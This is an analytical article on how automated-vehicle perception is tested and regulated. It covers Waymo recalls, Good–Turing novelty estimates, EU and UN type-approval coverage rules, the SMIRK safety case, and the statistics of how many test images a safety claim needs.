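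A collision in May 2026 led to one of the two recalls that Waymo filed in November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes the collision. The car recognised an officer's signal and stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction ahead cleared, and the car set off although the officer had not signalled it to go. It hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. The combination of a signal and a later blocked view develops over time, so no single image contains it.

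In all three cases the car at first recognised what mattered. The perception model could therefore have passed every test in a suite of images with full combination coverage, even if the suite had included the bus, the flood and the officer.

Other incidents don't belong in this group. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its car detected the child immediately, so a blocked view is the obvious explanation. A 2025 recall over collisions with chains and gates concerns a type of object rather than a combination. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes the incident that is hardest to classify, in which a Waymo car tried to overtake a police car that was weaving across a motorway to slow the traffic. This was an unusual arrangement of familiar things, but the published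 accounts don't separate what the car recognised from what it decided to do.

### Estimating how often something new turns up

With enough recordings, a developer can estimate how often its cars will meet a combination that none of them has met before. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fleet has recorded N encounters, and N₁ combinations occur exactly once among them, then

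chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ ÷ N.

If 50 combinations were seen only once in 100,000 encounters, the chance that the next encounter involves a new combination is 50/100,000, or 0.05%. A car with 1,000 encounters a day would meet a new combination about every two days.

An analyst can use a fleet's record to estimate the chance that the next encounter will involve a combination the fleet hasn't seen. Suppose the analyst removes one encounter at random and checks whether its combination still appears among the other 99,999. It will be missing only if the removed encounter was one of the 50 whose combinations appear only once, which has a chance of 0.05%. If the next encounter on the road comes from the same mix of traffic, its chance of involving a new combination is about the same.

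The standard error is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂) ÷ N, where N₂ is the number of combinations seen exactly twice. If N₂ is 20, the standard error is about 0.01 percentage points, so the true chance is probably between 0.03% and 0.07%.

That range covers only chance variation. The estimate also assumes that encounters are independent, but in Phoenix two cars met the same pickup within minutes. A simple count would list that combination twice and drop it from the one-offs, making the fleet's experience look more complete than it was. Labelling mistakes can have the opposite effect. If 0.1% of encounters were mislabelled and each mistake created a false one-off, there would be 100 of these on top of the 50 real ones, and the estimate would triple. The estimate no longer applies once a new city or a first winter changes the mix of traffic.

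Like combination coverage, the estimate depends on the list of attributes. Without an attribute for the angle of a towed vehicle, the pickup would count as an ordinary towed truck and the combination would not be new. With very detailed attributes, nearly every encounter would be a one-off. The estimate also covers only the chance of meeting a new combination, and a model that generalises well may handle most of these correctly.

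### Why fixing known cases may not be enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that rare cases can be individually negligible and still dominate the risk. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary vehicles. Each meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and each drives a billion miles of tests, after which its developer fixes every kind of surprise that occurred. The vehicles differ only in how many kinds exist:

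| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds that occur exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | None left, with luck | 1.01 million |

The second developer fixes about a thousand faults and improves the vehicle by 1%, because 99% of the kinds never occurred during testing. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because very many rare events together make up a large share of the total.

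The row for kinds that occur exactly once is derived from Koopman's numbers and is not in his slides. The two vehicles have the same number of surprises in testing, so a developer can't tell from the total which vehicle it has, but it can from the number of one-offs. For the second vehicle, about 990 of 1,000 surprises are one-offs, so by Good–Turing estimation the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 99%. For the first it is close to zero. A company with a large fleet could do this calculation on its own incidents, although it would first have to decide which incidents are of the same kind.

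Koopman's 2018 example shows what would follow if road hazards had a heavy-tailed distribution, but it doesn't show that they do. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) rightly concludes only that a heavy tail "could" prevent repeated driving, failing and fixing from reaching acceptable safety. It adds that vehicles will need a way to detect when they are facing something new.

Koopman claims in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, partly because ordinary things combine in so many ways. In one example, a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed and the person is just resting a hand on it, a car should stop, let them cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay until the worker turns the sign round. Any reasonable training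 set would include stop signs, poles and people.

The essay also defines every mistake by a fault-free vehicle as an edge case, so no crash could count against its claim. The school-bus recall fits this definition poorly, because a conflict between two features caused the behaviour and a software release triggered it.

The 2026 recalls also suggest that known problems can recur after a fix. In April and May, 13 Waymo cars drove into motorway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the zones, giving other hazards priority over them, or both. Waymo updated the software in June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, after which California banned the cars from its motorways and Waymo withdrew them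 from motorways nationwide.

The school-bus fix is also in doubt. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), shows that at least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January in Austin, a Waymo stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

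These failures recurred in situations the company already knew about, so new situations are only part of the problem. A fix may also cover fewer situations than its label suggests. "Construction zone", for example, includes ramps with closure signs, lanes behind cones and police vehicles blocking the way, and software that handles one may still fail on another.

### What a falling crash rate can answer

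The companies' best reply is that how often their vehicles crash matters more than how many ways they can fail. A fleet's crash rate includes every crash, whether its cause was common or had never occurred before, so a large heavy-tail risk should eventually show up in that rate. Human drivers also meet unusual combinations, and some drivers crash.

Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers strongly favour its vehicles. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites company figures from around December 2025 of 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's safety chief claims 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. By September 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers. If the 91% and 95% figures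 measure the same thing, the rate fell from 9% of the human level to 5% in under a year, while the fleet was growing.

This is good evidence against the idea that unusual combinations make these cars more dangerous than human drivers overall. It is weaker evidence about the rarest and worst outcomes. Koopman's comparison with lottery odds implies about one death per 97 million miles of driving in the United States. A fleet would need to drive about 290 million miles without a death to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that its death rate is lower. Ideally, those miles would all be on the same software, because the August 2025 release introduced a fault that miles driven on earlier versions could not have revealed.

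A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. The 12 citations for passing school buses and the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November involved no collisions, so they would not raise the rate.

A company can also argue that it spots near misses and fixes their causes before they lead to harm. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, consider this a possible safety argument, but one that has to account for edge cases that occur together. Cars running the same software tend to fail in the same way. The second Waymo reached the pickup minutes after the first, and seven of the 13 construction-zone events happened on a single day. No company can issue a fix that quickly, although it could warn its other cars to avoid the location.

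### Gaps in the record

The public record includes only events that somebody noticed. Passing a school bus is easy to notice because many buses carry cameras that film vehicles ignoring the stop arm. If an automated car detects a person with a bicycle late but still stops in time, usually only the company can know. Comparisons with human drivers are also affected by unrecorded events. In the Austin incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus, which would probably have gone unreported without the investigation into Waymo.

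Companies also control most of the details about these incidents. NHTSA knew of seven collisions with chains and gates when it asked Waymo about them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions nine more that the company disclosed during the inquiry. The standard form has a field for the cause of the defect, but it is empty or marked "not reported" in all five Waymo notices cited here. The Tempe account is much more detailed because investigators obtained the vehicle's data and a playback of what its sensors had recorded.

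Even that account lacks the comparison needed to identify a compositional failure. Investigators had two simulations of the crash. In Volvo's, the car's original emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. In Uber's, a later version of the software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and stopped the car in time. It kept an object's history when its label changed and also allowed for people crossing anywhere, so the simulation can't show which change prevented the collision. Volvo varied the pedestrian's walking speed and angle, and Uber varied the software, but neither simulation removed the bicycle or moved her to a crossing.

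## What type-approval rules ask manufacturers to show

Type approval lets an authority examine the manufacturer's evidence before a vehicle goes on sale, whereas after a crash or a recall, outsiders depend largely on what the company discloses. EU law requires the manufacturer to build test scenarios from combinations of conditions and the authority to check how well the tests cover them. It does not require t-way coverage at any strength, either for the perception model or for the whole vehicle. Published summaries of the new UN rules mention no such requirement either.

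### Risk compared with a human driver

The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route. It also covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, meaning no more risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

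The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is no more dangerous than a human driver, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The requirement for each scenario matters more for unusual combinations, because a good average can't make up for a scenario in which the vehicle is more dangerous. The protection this gives depends on how finely the manufacturer divides the scenarios. Suppose "pedestrian crosses away from a crossing" is a single scenario, and 1% of these pedestrians are pushing a bicycle in the dark. If the vehicle were ten times as likely as a human driver to hit that 1% but half as likely to hit the rest, its relative risk would be 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.595, so the scenario as a whole would look about 40% safer than human driving.

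For the overall comparison, a footnote gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the measure leads to an absence of unreasonable risk. Showing from driving alone that a fleet meets the limit, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take about 30 million hours without a death, or about five and a half years for 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day. A manufacturer seeking its first approval therefore has to rely mainly on other evidence. The footnote doesn't divide the limit between perception, planning and braking, so it implies no particular miss rate for pedestrians.

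### Scenarios built from combinations

The regulation lists a minimum set of scenarios, such as changing lanes, turning and avoiding a crossing pedestrian. It also requires the manufacturer to generate others from the operational design domain (ODD), in three categories: nominal, critical and failure.

For nominal scenarios, which cover ordinary traffic, the manufacturer lists the objects in the ODD and what each might do. The regulation's example has six entries for cyclists and three for pedestrians, who may cross at a crosswalk, cross elsewhere or walk beside the road. The combinations of objects, events and their interactions within the ODD make up the set of nominal scenarios. According to the regulation, manufacturers can also benefit from combining further descriptors, such as infrastructure, weather and visibility.

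This is similar to writing a domain model, but it leaves out the choice of strength t, which determines the size of a test suite. A manufacturer could combine each object with each event, vary the weather separately, and still follow the description. The example also has no entry for a person pushing a bicycle. Since it is only an example, a manufacturer whose vehicle will meet such people can't use the omission to justify leaving them out.

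Critical scenarios include edge cases, which the regulation describes as unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability. The vehicle must handle all "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenarios, and the manufacturer should not limit the values it tests to those already in databases. A person walking a bicycle across a dark road is easy to foresee, but it would be harder to argue that a manufacturer should have foreseen a pickup being towed backwards at an angle, at least before the Phoenix collisions.

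### Coverage without a threshold

Five passages in the regulation's Annex III deal with combinations or coverage:

| Passage | Subject | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1, Appendix 1 | Nominal scenarios | Combinations of objects, events and interactions make up the set |
| Part 2, point 3.5.5.2 | Manufacturer's test results | The authority may assess them by setting minimum coverage thresholds |
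| Part 2, point 3.5.5.4 | Manufacturer's test plans | The authority must check that they are robust enough, for example that they have "reasonable coverage" |
| Part 3, point 7 | Authority's choice of tests | It must define different combinations and provide "sufficient test coverage" |
| Part 4, point 3.4.2.3 | The simulator | The manufacturer may use coverage metrics for combinations of parameters |

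None of these passages gives a number or defines "reasonable" or "sufficient". An authority could therefore accept a test suite that covers only pairs, or insist on one that covers every 6-way combination. In the pedestrian model from Gladisch and colleagues, 6-way coverage took nearly 60 times as many tests as pairwise coverage. The only passage that mentions metrics for combinations is about the simulator, and those metrics are optional.

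The manufacturer may also keep its detailed safety analysis confidential but must let the authority inspect it, for instance at the manufacturer's offices. The model form for the assessor's report includes a review of test coverage and thresholds, but the model form for the results attached to the approval certificate doesn't. The certificate therefore need not show how much coverage the authority accepted.

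The authority uses spot checks to establish that the safety argument is understandable and logical and that the manufacturer has implemented it. It doesn't have to recheck everything. Suppose a manufacturer lists 1,000 combinations and the vehicle mishandles ten of them. If the authority tests 20 at random, it has about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the ten. An assessor who knows where detectors tend to fail could have a much better chance by choosing the difficult cases. The regulation calls for targeted checks and specifically mentions objects that are difficult to detect.

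The manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life, even if the authority finds the remaining risk acceptable and approves the system.

### Tests in front of the authority

Before granting approval, the authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where relevant to the ODD. These include 14 scenarios for collision avoidance. In one, a dummy pedestrian crosses at 5 km/h, including when other objects such as a ball or a shopping bag are present. In another, the vehicle has to avoid something it can't drive over, such as a fallen bicycle.

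None of the 14 scenarios mentions a person pushing a bicycle, but the authority can ask for additional scenarios within the ODD and chooses the combinations of test parameters. It could therefore stage a version of the Tempe crash, with a dummy pushing a bicycle across a dark road away from any crossing.

The regulation is more exact about what counts as a pass. It states that its requirements allow pass and fail criteria to be derived for all safety-relevant combinations of parameters, not only those in the tests. The rule for someone moving into the vehicle's lane shows how this works. The vehicle must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is longer than

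v ÷ (2β) + ρ + τ ÷ 2,

where v is the speed at which the vehicle is closing in, β its maximum deceleration, ρ the time it needs to start braking and τ the time it needs to reach full deceleration. For most vehicles, the regulation sets these at 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the limit is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

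These limits apply in all environmental conditions, so a manufacturer can't use darkness to excuse a collision. The formula doesn't include clothing, background or what a person is carrying, so the same criterion applies to every combination of them. It doesn't specify which combinations the authority should test.

At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h. The first rule would not have applied to Uber's car in Tempe, which was driving faster than 60 km/h, but the general duty to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions would have.

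The regulation's examples of test parameters mostly concern movement and road layout (speed, target position and lane curvature), though they also include brightness. The manufacturer must show that perception is robust against faulty sensor data and adverse environmental conditions, but that wording fits degraded images better than compositional failures. The vehicle must also detect and respond to all relevant objects within its ODD, a more general requirement that partly covers compositional failures. The manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control in untested conditions, but the regulation sets no standard of proof for this.

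### When a simulation counts as evidence

Manufacturers may use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or road, but it can't replace the required physical tests. They also have to show that the simulator is valid for each scenario they simulate by comparing its results with those of physical tests.

Part 4 of the annex sets out how to validate the simulator. The manufacturer first checks the simulator's code, estimates its numerical errors and finds out which inputs affect the results most. It then compares simulated results with real measurements, using agreement thresholds it has justified in advance. Finally, it estimates the remaining uncertainty and, where necessary, adds a safety margin. The authority reviews the documentation and may run its own physical tests.

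The detection rate is one permitted measure for the comparison. An average rate would be weak evidence for unusual combinations, because a detector could find 98% of pedestrians both in the simulator and on the road but miss different ones in each. The simulator must be valid "for the scenario concerned", which gives an authority good grounds to ask for a comparison on the unusual combination itself. The two results can be far apart, as the real photographs of minivans showed.

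The manufacturer must also choose enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator will behave the same way outside them. The same kind of inference causes difficulty with perception models, and the regulation doesn't explain how many scenarios would justify it. The passage on combination coverage helps somewhat. It concerns a search for inputs that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic, and a covering array would make that search systematic.

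### Reports after approval

Once the vehicle is in service, the manufacturer must immediately notify authorities of any collision that happens while the system is driving and causes an injury needing medical assistance, damage above a threshold or an airbag deployment. It must report certain other events, such as driving outside the ODD, within a month, and send the approval authority a report every year.

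The most useful duty for unusual combinations applies when a manufacturer changes the vehicle to deal with a newly discovered and significant safety problem that involves an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must report this within a month and describe any scenario it had not anticipated. Authorities could add such scenarios to the tests they request from other manufacturers.

Near misses are less certain to appear. The regulation's definition of a non-critical occurrence includes an emergency manoeuvre that prevents a collision, but its list of reportable occurrences doesn't include these manoeuvres separately. The annual figures are totals per hour or per kilometre, so they wouldn't show a pattern such as most late detections involving people with bicycles. An authority that suspected such a pattern could ask for the underlying data.

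### A short list for parking

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) leaves the wording on coverage unchanged but adds a separate set of tests for automated parking. Until then, EU approval of driverless vehicles was limited to small series of at most 1,500 registrations per type each year. The amendment prepares for the approval of unlimited numbers of cars with automated parking at speeds of up to 30 km/h.

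The new tests include some explicit combinations. The manufacturer states the size of the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the tester places an object of that size in eight positions on the car's path. One position is behind a curve, others are on ramps, and the last is behind a curve on a ramp. In another test, the tester randomly places objects on the path that the sensors have difficulty detecting, such as objects that contrast weakly with the background.

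A fixed list is practical in a car park, where speeds are low and layouts are of only a few kinds. Manufacturers could train a system for the eight positions, but the authority sets the pass and fail criteria and may require further conditions or request more scenarios. EU law has no comparable list for city streets.

### One UN text under two agreements

The UN's vehicle-rules forum approved UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June 2026. According to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, they contain identical rules for two overlapping groups of countries. Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. The global regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition and whose members include the United States, Canada and China.

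Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement, who have six months to object. It takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives an expected start date about a month after the vote, which conflicts with the notice.

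The UN rules are structured much like the EU's. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the forum's documents, lists four main duties for manufacturers: a safety management system, tests in simulation and on tracks and roads, a documented safety case, and monitoring after the vehicle goes into service. The law firm Sidley, in its review of the draft, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The safety case has to show that no unreasonable risk remains. Authorities judge whether the test environments are suitable, and under the draft they could require demonstrations, audits or further tests.

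The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposed explanation in which this is a general concept and manufacturers are expected to explain how they determine and apply it. A manufacturer might therefore need to explain how well such a driver would notice a person with a bicycle in the dark.

Manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences" involving vehicles in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The European Commission has since proposed objective, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence. It also presented research on indicators that could detect near misses. In a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and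 1 is perfect. A similar indicator for pedestrians could help identify late detections that don't lead to a collision.

### Paragraph 8.3.2.1.2

Section 8 of the UN regulation deals with how an authority assesses the manufacturer's evidence, and paragraph 8.3.2.1.2 is the one that concerns test coverage. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of it for the guidance that will accompany the regulation. Assessors could evaluate coverage by four items and the ways they depend on each other:

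- the operational environment, such as an unlit road;
- behavioural competency, such as giving way to a pedestrian;
- the type of scenario, such as a person crossing ahead;
- compliance with the rules of the road.

According to a footnote, no single item is enough to document coverage. A tester could therefore treat the four items as attributes and build a covering array from them. But the published summary of the proposal includes no strength or threshold, and the items are so broad that "person crossing ahead" would count as covered whether or not the person had a bicycle.

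SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed that an assessor could identify missing scenarios and ask for additional test evidence under agreed protocols, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Approval of the manufacturer's test scenarios* (2026). The assessor could also ask for variations in starting conditions, parameter ranges or the environment. This would help with unusual combinations that the manufacturer hadn't listed. But requests would have to be reasonable and compatible with the manufacturer's test tools. If a simulator can't show a person holding a bicycle, the manufacturer might argue that a request for that scenario is incompatible.

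The authority can also run confirmatory tests under paragraph 8.3.3.1. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Confirmatory testing/approval of manufacturer's scenarios* (2026), SAE proposed describing their purpose as verifying that the manufacturer's testing is accurate, except for road tests that can't be repeated exactly. Repeating a manufacturer's tests can expose wrong results, but it can't reveal a combination that the manufacturer left out. SAE's other proposal is more important for finding such omissions.

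Under the European Commission's explanation of confirmatory tests, assessors could choose scenarios using the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of this explanation, the tests could take place inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it, and could be virtual within the simulator's capability. A virtual test of perception would share the simulator's weaknesses, so an authority would be wise to repeat at least some of the unusual combinations in physical tests.

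The four items and the right to request missing scenarios are not yet settled guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) traces the draft from the spring, through a Brussels meeting that dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes, to a revised version in September. Adoption is possible in March 2027. The latest version is dated 13 November 2026. Its summary at GlobalAutoRegs lists test environments and safety cases among its topics but does not mention the four items or the right to request scenarios.

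The paragraph may also change. In September the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in the regulation have no matching assessment provision in section 8, and vice versa. It asked whether to keep, align, simplify or remove section 8, or merge it into other sections.

### Standards that are not law

International standards offer more detailed methods. ISO 21448, the source of the concept of a triggering condition, is meant to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, including those nobody has yet identified. ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy for describing an ODD, which a tester could start from when building a domain model. ISO 34505 covers how to evaluate scenarios and generate test cases, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles.

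These documents are voluntary unless a law makes them binding. The EU regulation requires assessors to be competent in ISO/PAS 21448, an earlier version of ISO 21448, and in ISO 26262, which covers faults, but it does not require manufacturers to comply with either. An assessor with that training may well ask which combinations could trigger a missed detection, but the manufacturer can answer using a method other than those in the standards.

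### Work planned until 2029

The first version of the UN rules did not address a taxonomy for describing ODDs, according to a list at GlobalAutoRegs. Without a common taxonomy, two manufacturers could each report 95% coverage of pairs using completely different attributes, and an authority would have no simple way to compare the two figures. The working group on the rules has until January 2029 to deliver its next proposals. A new task force on exchanging information about scenarios could also help if it lets authorities learn about unusual combinations that have caused trouble elsewhere.

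Other proposals could make it harder to introduce a specific test of perception. In October 2026 the Netherlands presented a management system for artificial intelligence that would regulate how a company handles data, develops models and checks changes. Its stated advantages include that individual products would not need AI test procedures and model updates would not need new approvals. An audit of such a system could establish that a company looks for gaps in its training data, but not that a particular detector recognises people pushing bicycles.

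Japan has asked the group to consider end-to-end systems, noting that their decisions are hard to inspect and sometimes hard to reproduce. Such a system might have no object list to which a rule requiring t-way coverage could apply.

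## From test results to a safety argument that an authority can accept

The EU and UN rules leave open how much testing of combinations is enough, so the manufacturer has to argue that its results show an acceptable risk, and the authority has to judge the argument. For a perception model, the argument might go like this:

1. The description of the operational design domain (ODD) lists every condition that affects perception.
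2. The test suite contains every combination of those conditions up to a chosen size.
3. The model finds the right objects in the tests.
4. It will therefore find them in other images from the same ODD.
5. The objects it still misses will cause so few collisions that the risk is acceptable.

Manufacturers usually keep their safety cases confidential, but one complete case is public and small enough to check step by step.

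### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the safety case for the perception model in SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK assists a human driver, so it isn't an ADS, but its safety argument has much the same structure as an ADS's would. The safety case consists of 34 documents and follows AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine-learning components.

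When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, part of the "safety cage", checks whether the object resembles the training images. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes both checks, because braking hard for a harmless object is also dangerous.

The central claim is that the model meets its safety requirements throughout a very narrow ODD: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team simulated eight human figures, each moving in 616 different ways. They trained the model on three figures, used two for their own tests and kept three for verification (a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker). Engineers who hadn't helped develop the model ran the verification, with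 these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

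Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with its safety cage meets every requirement. The last row has two limits because the written requirement allows 1% of sequences, while the results table uses 3%. SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

The average miss rate also hides how often SMIRK missed one of the pedestrian figures, the construction worker. Borg and colleagues checked slices of the data, such as running pedestrians, women and children, and identified children as the most troublesome group that still met the limits. With the cage on, 2,927 of the missed detections were within 50 metres. The child accounts for 249 of these and the woman for at most 87, which leaves about 2,590 for the construction worker. He appeared in roughly 30,900 of the images at that distance, so SMIRK missed him in about 8% of them, above the 7% limit. They don't report this rate, but it follows from their tables.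 Without the cage, the detector missed him in only 54 images at any distance. Perhaps the cage rejected him because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training images.

All but one of the slices use a single attribute; the exception breaks down the results for children by distance. The case therefore contains little evidence about how the model performs on combinations. To test the whole system, the team ran 25 simulated drives with pedestrians, which they describe as covering every pair of values across six attributes. The drives contain only 21 of the 30 possible pairs of appearance (six values) and walking direction (five values), and none has a child moving straight towards the car. Covering all 30 would take at least 30 drives, because each drive can contain only one of these pairs.

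### How many images a claim needs

If a model misses a share p of the objects in some combination, its chance of passing n independent tests without a miss is (1 − p)^n. To support a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 1%, which takes 299 tests without a miss. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give the general approximation n ≈ −ln(α) ÷ p, where α is the accepted chance of error. At 95% confidence, n is about 3 ÷ p.

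With ten attributes of four values each, 300 images per combination come to:

| Miss rate below 1% for every | Value patterns per choice of attributes | Images needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | 16 | 4,800 |
| Triple | 64 | 19,200 |
| Full scene | 1,048,576 | About 315 million |

The first two numbers are manageable because each image counts towards 45 pairs and 120 triples. Both are calculated for a balanced table in which every pattern occurs equally often.

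These are also minimums because some pairs could pass by luck. If the true miss rate were exactly 1% for each of the 720 pairs, about 36 would do so. To be 95% confident about all the pairs together, a tester would need about 950 images of each, or roughly 15,000 in total.

Requiring no misses also rejects good models. A detector with a miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the claimed rate, has less than a 1% chance of processing 4,800 images without a miss. An authority could allow one miss per combination, but each combination would then need about 470 images instead of 300.

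If a suite omits a dangerous triple, as one of the four-row suites for bicycle, darkness and crossing did, adding more images of every pair doesn't help. Even if the suite includes the triple, an average can hide failures on it. Suppose a model is tested on 300 people pushing bicycles in the dark, and it misses all ten who are away from a crossing but detects the others. Its miss rate for the pair of bicycle and darkness is 3.3%, which is within SMIRK's 7% limit.

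Testing the whole ODD at random would avoid having to choose t but would take far more images. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that proving directly that perception is safer than human driving in Germany would take between 1.5 trillion and 23,000 trillion labelled frames. The range is wide because the estimate depends on assumptions such as how much safer than people the public expects a machine to be. Labelling the frames would cost at least €1.16 trillion.

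### When images are not independent

Three hundred frames of one pedestrian, filmed over ten seconds, count as far fewer than 300 independent tests. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that frames are nearly uncorrelated once the car has driven ten metres. On that assumption, ten seconds at 50 km/h would count as about 14 independent tests, and 14 passes support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 19%. Even 14 is too high a count, because every frame shows the same pedestrian.

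If the images come in groups of m and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of tests is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 30 images each of 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 images are worth about 194 independent ones.

SMIRK's 208,884 verification images come from 1,888 simulated runs and use only three pedestrian figures. The misses also cluster. With the cage on, SMIRK missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more misses, but the measured share was 2.3%, about six times as high.

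Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied what an assessor can conclude from tests when failures may be correlated. They look for the least confidence that the evidence justifies, given what the assessor believed before the tests. Assuming that failures are independent is sometimes harmless, but it can make a claim too optimistic. In some cases, a record without failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. A plausible reason is that a system whose failures come in rare bursts would also be expected to produce a record without failures, while isolated failures are evidence against bursts.

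They also found that unless an assessor has enough confidence before testing starts, even good results will eventually lower it. The safety argument therefore can't depend on test results alone and must also use what is known about the training data and the model's weaknesses.

A manufacturer that claims 300 tests of a combination should be able to show close to 300 different encounters.

### From coverage to risk

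A covering array gives rare and common combinations similar weight, but risk depends on how often a car meets each one and how much harm a miss does. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide the possible inputs into cells and calculate the overall failure rate as

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the failure rate in cell i and Opᵢ is the chance that an input in operation falls into that cell. To turn this into a risk, one multiplies each term by the harm that a failure in the cell would cause.

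The invented figures below show how much the weights matter. In this example, a miss causes a serious injury in 10% of cases by day and 40% on dark roads, where cars travel faster.

| Pedestrian | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Misses per million encounters | Serious injuries per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, day | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 90 |
| Walking, dark | 9.5% | 1% | 950 | 380 |
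| Pushing a bicycle, day | 0.4% | 1% | 40 | 4 |
| Pushing a bicycle, dark | 0.1% | 30% | 300 | 120 |

A test suite with equal numbers of each combination would give a miss rate of 8%, compared with about 0.2% in traffic. In the suite, people pushing bicycles in the dark account for 93% of the misses, so a developer would probably fix that combination first. Yet people simply walking in the dark suffer three times as many injuries as those pushing bicycles. The developer still can't ignore the bicycle combination, because 12% of those encounters end in a serious injury and the EU requires acceptable risk in each scenario as well as overall.

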